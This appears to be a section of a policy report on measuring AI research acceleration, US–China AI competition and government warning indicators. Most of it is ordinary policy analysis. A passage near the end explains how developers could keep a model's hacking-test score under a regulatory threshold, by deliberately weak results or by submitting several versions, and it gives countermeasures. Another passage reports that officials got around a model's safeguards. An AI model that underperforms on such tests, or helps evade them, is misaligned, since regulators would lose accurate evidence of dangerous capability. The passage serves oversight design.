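According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report expressed less confidence in this. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An official who had read only the public version would have been too confident that they had not.

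Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed where redactions mattered, which makes its judgement more credible. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

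Progress is also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* from METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. Anthropic's task-based tests have begun to saturate. An acceleration could therefore continue without showing up in the scores.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure

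AI companies often cite how much of their code AI writes. By the middle of 2026, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

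Writing code is also only part of the work, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for training runs to finish. Suppose coding takes 30 per cent of the time needed to produce a better model, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole process then takes 74 per cent as long as before (0.7 + 0.3/8), so it is only 1.36 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the process would be only 1.43 times as fast.

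Employees' own impressions are no better a guide. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. If this were true of all research labour and computing power stayed the same, software progress would be 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula (12^0.55), still about twice METR's estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even a fourfold gain, which would mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour.

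Formal surveys have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse answers and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

An internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster is more useful, because it measures the result. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold in April 2026. But this is a single task with a clear score, the kind AI does best.

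The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. AI's contribution may have changed in between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

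### Other causes of the acceleration

Even a real acceleration need not come from AI doing research. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help researchers much. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the emergence of reasoning models, which laboratories train with a lot of reinforcement learning.

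In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's later acceleration may be the same event as the one in 2024. He points out that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its rate of progress once, at a different time.

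METR partly agrees with this. It thinks causes unrelated to AI assistance probably contributed a good deal to the speed-up of late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Most of the evidence that might separate the effect of AI assistance from that of better reinforcement learning is redacted.

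Public data also show the acceleration less clearly. IFP reported that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own measurements did. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at public models can still describe Mythos as a single jump on an unchanged trend, but the newer internal models make that view hard to defend. If he is right, outsiders will see each acceleration only after the laboratories release the models that show it.

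### How a lead could widen

The speed of research matters to a state because a faster leader can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader moving at the same speed, and the leader then doubles its speed. A year later, the follower will need 18 months at its own speed to reach the leader's current position. But the lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and that will have risen only from six months to nine.

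Whether AI speeds up only the leader's research depends on which models and chips the follower can use. Chinese laboratories can also use AI for research, including their own models and the American ones they can access. But if AI research becomes mostly automatic, their shortage of chips and lack of access to unreleased American models would tend to widen the gap.

IFP describes several ways that might not happen. Full automation might only keep progress on its current trend as new advances become harder to find. Laboratories might run short of data, or gains in fields with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. Forecasts of full automation also differ. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that it will come by 2028, while in a simple METR model, AI does more than 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032.

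### What a government could learn about a rival

A government can learn far more about laboratories on its own territory than about those in a rival country. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and the data behind it. Officials would then also see what Anthropic had kept from METR. Partway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

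American officials could not use a subpoena to get information from a laboratory in Beijing, but they can estimate how many chips it has and how much electricity it uses, read its papers, follow its hiring and test the models it releases. The released models show the minimum that the laboratory can do.

If the developer of an open-weight model also publishes the version from before reinforcement learning, analysts can calculate the pretraining loss themselves, using text the model did not see in training. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would let them compare models from different companies. Repeating this for each release would show whether a rival's progress in pretraining was speeding up, though only after the fact.

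None of this would show officials how good the laboratory's newest internal model was, or how much of its research was done by AI. For that, they would need a human source or access to the laboratory's computers. IFP wants intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI development. A single stolen loss figure would be of little use without the test text and knowing how the model splits it into tokens. A series of figures from one laboratory would be much more useful, because it would show a change in pace even if the level was hard to interpret.

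A stolen series would leave wide uncertainty about the cause. METR had eleven weeks, internal data and Anthropic's cooperation, and its estimate of the company's speed-up still ran from 1.3 to 3. An intelligence service with only fragmentary data should expect a wider range for a Chinese laboratory, probably one that includes no speed-up.

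## Which indicators governments should monitor

When an intelligence service can learn only a few things about a rival's AI programme, its priorities depend on how officials think AI produces power. Officials who expect the country with the best model to prevail will want figures on unreleased models, while those who think widespread use matters more will learn more from surveys of factories and ministries.

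| What decides the contest | Indicators to watch first |
|---|---|
| A lead at the frontier | Capability gap in months, including unreleased models; distillation and chip smuggling |
| Adoption and market share | Depth of use at home; share of other countries' AI infrastructure |
| Compute | Chips owned, rented and manufactured; electricity |
| No single thing | Different indicators for each kind of contest |

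### A lead at the frontier

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) ranks the capability of the best models above domestic adoption, global distribution and political stability as a front of competition between the United States and China. Its reasons are that a state can put a new capability, such as finding software weaknesses, into use within weeks, and that better models speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials and help to build their own successors. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability by 2028.

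Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, so its premises need checking. Its claim about weeks is the most doubtful. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin points out that accrediting a model for classified American military networks can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude.

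Slow fielding can cancel a lead in models. A country's lead in usable capability is its lead in models, plus the time its rival takes to field a model, minus the time its own forces take. Suppose the United States is six months ahead in models and takes 12 months to field one, while China takes six. The American lead in the field is then zero (6 + 6 − 12). With Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months for the lead in models, the lead in the field would be 6 to 18 months. China's six-month fielding time is an assumption, since Graylin reports only that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays.

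Anthropic's position partly holds up against this objection. A small team of government hackers may be able to use a new model long before the rest of the armed forces, and the US government can shorten its own accreditation process more easily than it can speed up research. Anthropic also accepts that China could make up for less capable models by adopting AI faster. Officials who hold this theory should therefore track how long each country takes to field new models, as well as the capability gap between those models.

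### Adoption and market share

Graylin regards diffusion, meaning how widely and effectively industries use AI, as the key metric because he thinks models are becoming a commodity. He notes that in 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed almost every month. When good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes from those who build them to those who use them best. Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. David Sacks's 80 per cent test, by contrast, concerns whose technology the rest of the world uses.

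The premise fails for some of the abilities that matter most to security. Models that look interchangeable to office workers can differ greatly at hacking, as Kimi K3 did from its American competitors. Graylin replies that such leads are brief, and later events mostly support him, since an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5 within five months. But a state can steal many secrets in five months, and its rival cannot take them back. Adoption is a better guide to how two economies will grow over decades than to the danger in the next year.

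### Compute

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call AI chips the currency of economic power. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn capital directly into labour, and its strength will depend on how good its agents are and how many chips it has to run them. Anthropic agrees that compute is essential on every front. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage would halve if Nvidia doubled its output while Huawei's stayed the same, so the fall does not imply that Huawei will produce less.

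The main difficulty is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, it falls ninefold in two years, so a country with a ninth of the leader's compute can by then train a model as capable as the leader's present one without adding chips. Anthropic argues that finding better methods also takes compute, so the country with more chips keeps moving ahead.

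This answer is good if the contest is relative, as when one side's AI defenders face the other's AI attackers, but weak if a fixed level of ability is enough, as it is for breaking into old, unpatched computers.

### Could a lead be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on rivals, and so durable that they cannot undo it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals by conventional means, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear those weapons, perhaps because it could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, so only this level would be decisive against a nuclear power.

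For AI to give the leading country a military advantage, that country would have to, among other things, turn better research into working weapons before its rival caught up. If AI made military research ten times as fast, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of research at the ordinary pace. But laying sensors across an ocean could take longer than two years, in which case the rival would have the same designs before the leader finished building.

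The weapon would also have to work almost perfectly the first time. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 12 submarines, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 is only 54 per cent (0.95¹²). Even at 99 per cent for each, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one survives, and few governments would accept that risk when one submarine can destroy several cities.

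Rivals could copy the technology or steal it. Graylin notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Rivals might also act before the leader finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that fears a monopoly to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists. But rivals can sabotage only what they notice in time, and the speed of research inside a laboratory is one of the hardest things for an outsider to measure.

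A lead of six months, or even two years, therefore seems unlikely to give one nuclear power a monopoly over another. Subnuclear dominance over a weaker state is much more plausible. A monopoly would become more plausible if AI sped up manufacturing as much as research, or if a leader made several years of progress before anyone outside noticed.

### No finish line

Some analysts reject the idea of a single race because they doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage. Graylin distinguishes four kinds of race: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race in which countries compete for users and developers. He thinks the United States concentrates on the first two and China on the others. The June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* also treats the two countries as following different strategies.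 Even Anthropic says there is no finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

This view fits the evidence better than the others, but it gives officials little help in choosing what to watch. With enough contests to choose from, a government can always find one it is winning. Graylin illustrates this risk when he cites an Australian think tank's finding that China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies. That ranking mainly reflects influential research papers, which are a long way from practical use. A government can avoid this problem by naming the contest before it chooses indicators.

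### From an outcome to a list of indicators

In the framework GAO published in May 2026, analysts choose an outcome, select drivers and signals for it, analyse the data and then develop policy options. GAO's worked example is a country's ability to influence global AI standards, the shared rules that help systems from different countries work together. A government that wants to withstand AI-enabled cyberattack can follow the same four steps, but it will monitor different indicators.

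The first step is to define a specific outcome, such as keeping power, hospitals and payments running, or restoring them within a day, when attackers use the best models they can obtain. GAO defines competitiveness as doing as well as other countries or better. That definition suits standards, but rank matters much less for defence, because a country could have the best-protected hospitals in the world and still lose them to an attack.

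The second step is to choose the indicators. The left column below comes from GAO, and the right one shows what could replace it.

| | Influence on standards | Withstanding AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Research spending; participation in standards bodies; policies for open-source models; market dominance | Speed of installing patches; defenders' access to the best models; staff watching networks at night; working backups |
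| Signals | AI patents and publications; number of notable models; share of the 100 largest software firms | Success rate of friendly attackers using AI; time taken to restore services in exercises; systems with known, unrepaired weaknesses |

The two lists have no indicators in common. GAO treats a high ratio of open-source to proprietary models as a sign of influence, because other countries build on open models and adopt their makers' methods. But for a government worried about attacks, more open models could be a bad sign, since criminals can download them too.

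The third step is to analyse the data, starting with whether each measure captures what the analysts want. In GAO's example, the analysts first count membership of ISO, the international standards organisation, then switch to the level of participation when they learn that only full members can vote. The cyber equivalent would be to count the hospitals that have restored their systems from a backup, rather than all those that own one.

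Analysts may also combine indicators into one score, and how they combine them can change the ranking. Suppose two countries each receive scores from 0 to 1 for patching and recovery.

| | Patching | Recovery | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Country B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Country A scores higher on the average because its patching makes up for its poor recovery, but Country B scores higher on the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together), which penalises a low score on either measure. GAO recommends a sensitivity analysis to check whether the result holds when such choices change. A's lead on a weighted average disappears if patching gets less than about 44 per cent of the weight. The geometric mean is the better choice for this outcome because attackers look for weaknesses.

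The fourth step is to turn drivers into policy options. A government could pay for automatic patching in hospitals, give defenders early access to new models or replace equipment that nobody can update. GAO suggests comparing options by size of effect, cost, ease of implementation and uncertainty. Chip export controls would rank low on this list because they do nothing about criminals who have already downloaded a capable model, but they would probably rank near the top if the goal were to keep a research lead over China.

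GAO designed its framework for broad trends and excluded changes in particular organisations' software. A yearly assessment of this kind would show that hospitals install patches too slowly, but could easily miss the arrival of a single model like Claude Mythos Preview.

### One number for national AI power

Some analysts want a general measure of national AI power that does not depend on one outcome. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose four measures for AI systems that pursue goals autonomously:

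- total computing power, in zettaFLOPS
- the number of frontier models in the newest generation
- the number in the last three generations
- the number across all generations

At the end of 2025, the United States had an estimated computing power of nearly 13 zettaFLOPS and China about 1.4. One zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations per second, roughly the combined speed of a million H100 chips. Two further ratios measure sovereignty as the shares of a country's computing power and frontier models that come from domestic sources. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power, which requires the newest aircraft, enough of them and long experience of building them. They call the measures notional and have not set weights for them.

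These measures would be difficult to combine into a single score. A model in the newest generation appears in all three model counts, so an unweighted sum would count it three times. Four companies with nearly identical models would also outscore one company with a much better model. The researchers deliberately leave out improvements in efficiency, so if a country's methods became three times as efficient while its chips stayed the same, its computing score would not change.

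Power and sovereignty can also move in opposite directions. A country that has one zettaFLOPS of its own and rents another doubles its computing power, but its sovereignty falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Officials need to see both changes, because the owner can cut off the rented half in a crisis. A combined index could show no change. GAO advises analysts to break composite scores into their parts, which are more useful here than any total.

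### Warning systems

Indicators chosen for a yearly assessment may change too slowly to warn anyone. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, propose a faster system for the United States. They wrote the memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to track four things in rival countries:

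- computing infrastructure
- model capabilities and research
- movements of skilled people
- official thinking about how to use AI

The office would work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director to identify signs that a capability was approaching a dangerous level. The government would decide in advance how to respond to those signs, for example by tightening export controls or spending more on automated defence. Rosen and Covino also want CAISI to test companies' internal models, because existing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release.

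In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses. They note that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, yet no single one of these events changed policy dramatically. In their view, officials struggle to set a threshold in advance, disagree about what it means once a model crosses it, and need to fit their response to circumstances they could not foresee.

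Yet the same report recommends "clear reassessment triggers". Officials would revisit their assumptions if, for instance, AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. The main difference between the two proposals is therefore that Rosen and Covino would have a trigger lead to a policy, whereas Sarma and colleagues would have it lead to a review.

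False alarms are a good reason to be cautious about acting on a single indicator. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival gains a dangerous new capability. An indicator detects this 90 per cent of the time, but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival has gained the capability is only 32 per cent (0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095)). If officials wait for two independent indicators of this quality to agree, the chance rises to 81 per cent, but they will miss 19 per cent of the real cases instead of 10 per cent. Two indicators that depend on the same laboratory's figures are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

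The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A government can safely commit in advance to an emergency meeting, a new round of tests or an urgent warning to hospitals, because these do little harm if the alarm is false. New export controls are more damaging and harder to reverse, so a government should decide on them when the alarm comes. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could start a war, and no government should link it to an indicator that is wrong two times out of three.

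The trip-wire argument also has a weakness. If governments did nothing when models passed earlier thresholds, that may be because nobody had agreed on a response. Governments without a plan can also act without careful deliberation, as the American government did in June 2026.

Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each policy to a different kind of evidence. Governments should introduce security measures when someone demonstrates a capability, before companies deploy it. They can wait for signs in the labour market before helping displaced workers, provided they have already built the necessary programmes. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and starting it is wasteful.

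They also think annual assessments will be too slow if progress is fast, and their own report illustrates this. Early in 2026 they judged that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations alone in fields such as hacking. By April, Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network.

### What governments have acted on

The United States has acted on test results, but its thresholds are secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

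Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that this is voluntary and that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days. Trump withdrew it in May over concern that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). A 90-day wait would have used up half of a lead of about six months, but only in released models, since the companies could have continued their research.

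The government acted before the agencies had finished and without a published threshold. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

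Anthropic said the US directive to halt foreign access to its newest models gave no specific details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls unprecedented. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

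If those reports are right, the government responded to two indicators together, strong hacking ability and weak safeguards. Combining them is sensible, because a model's hacking ability does little harm while its safeguards hold. But the directive was poorly matched to these indicators, because nationality is a crude way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. It also cut off foreign defenders.

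The White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported Sacks' warning that such limits put the American lead at risk, and cited two evaluations suggesting that Chinese systems had already caught up in hacking. But UK AISI's July study found that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still several months behind. If the evaluations Axios cited had been right, the restriction would have been much harder to justify, because foreign attackers could have used Chinese models instead.

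The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was complete but did not publish it or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) described the arrangement as de facto licensing, but did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with other governments. Such sharing matters to Britain, whose testing depends on access to American models. UK AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

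| Government | Indicator | Instrument | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip performance | Export licences | Published |
| United States | Hacking ability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Classified |
| United States | Hacking ability and weak safeguards, June 2026 | Export control directive | None published |
| Britain | Results on cyber ranges | Public advice to organisations | None published |
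| China | Spread of AI through the economy | National targets | 70 per cent by 2027, 90 per cent by 2030 |
| China | Reliance on American chips | Approval of purchases | None published |

American chip controls are based on a driver, computing power, and predate today's hacking tests. Their advantage is that anyone can calculate whether a chip exceeds the limit. Britain has mostly used its tests to inform defenders, as it did after the Zero Energy result.

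China's choices fit the theory that adoption and self-reliance decide the contest. According to Graylin, Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and the government has pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to domestic chips before release. Chinese regulators also review models before the public can use them, but their rules focus on what a model may say, so approval is poor evidence about its hacking ability.

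### When an indicator becomes a target

Sarma and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people try to optimise it. Chip controls are an example. The American rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which complied with the rules because its connection was slower, but kept most of the H100's computing performance. DeepSeek used it to train the model behind R1. The US government removed the connection-speed test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which complied with the stricter rule and was still useful to Chinese developers.

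If governments regulate models that score above a threshold for hacking ability, developers will have a reason to want low scores. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories could "game" such benchmarks to avoid regulation. They might not even need to weaken a model, because some will score below the threshold by chance. If the limit is 50 per cent on a test of 40 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55 per cent will score below it about 21 per cent of the time. If its developer can submit three nearly identical versions, the chance that at least one scores below the limit is about 51 per cent (1 − 0.79³). Testers can prevent this by choosing which version to examine and by averaging repeated runs.

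Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to aim just below it, so the American government has good reason to classify its tests. But investors and executives told Axios they wanted rules rather than case-by-case decisions, and a developer cannot plan around a limit it does not know. A secret threshold also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it equally to every company. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests and the consequences of a high score, while keeping the tasks and the exact limit secret.

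Policy can distort an indicator even when nobody tries to cheat. The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on release dates, so a government review that delays American releases by a month will shrink the gap by up to a month. An official who attributed the change to Chinese progress might then call for looser rules or tighter chip controls, even though the review had caused it.

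Published forecasts can have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to meet. A forecast that China will soon catch up may lead Americans who believe it to invest more, which could keep China behind and make the forecast look wrong.

Some indicators are hard to improve without improving the thing they measure. For example, a government could switch a hospital to its backups on a date the staff do not know in advance, and time how long the wards take to get their records back. A hospital that practised only to pass this test would also get better at recovering from an attack.
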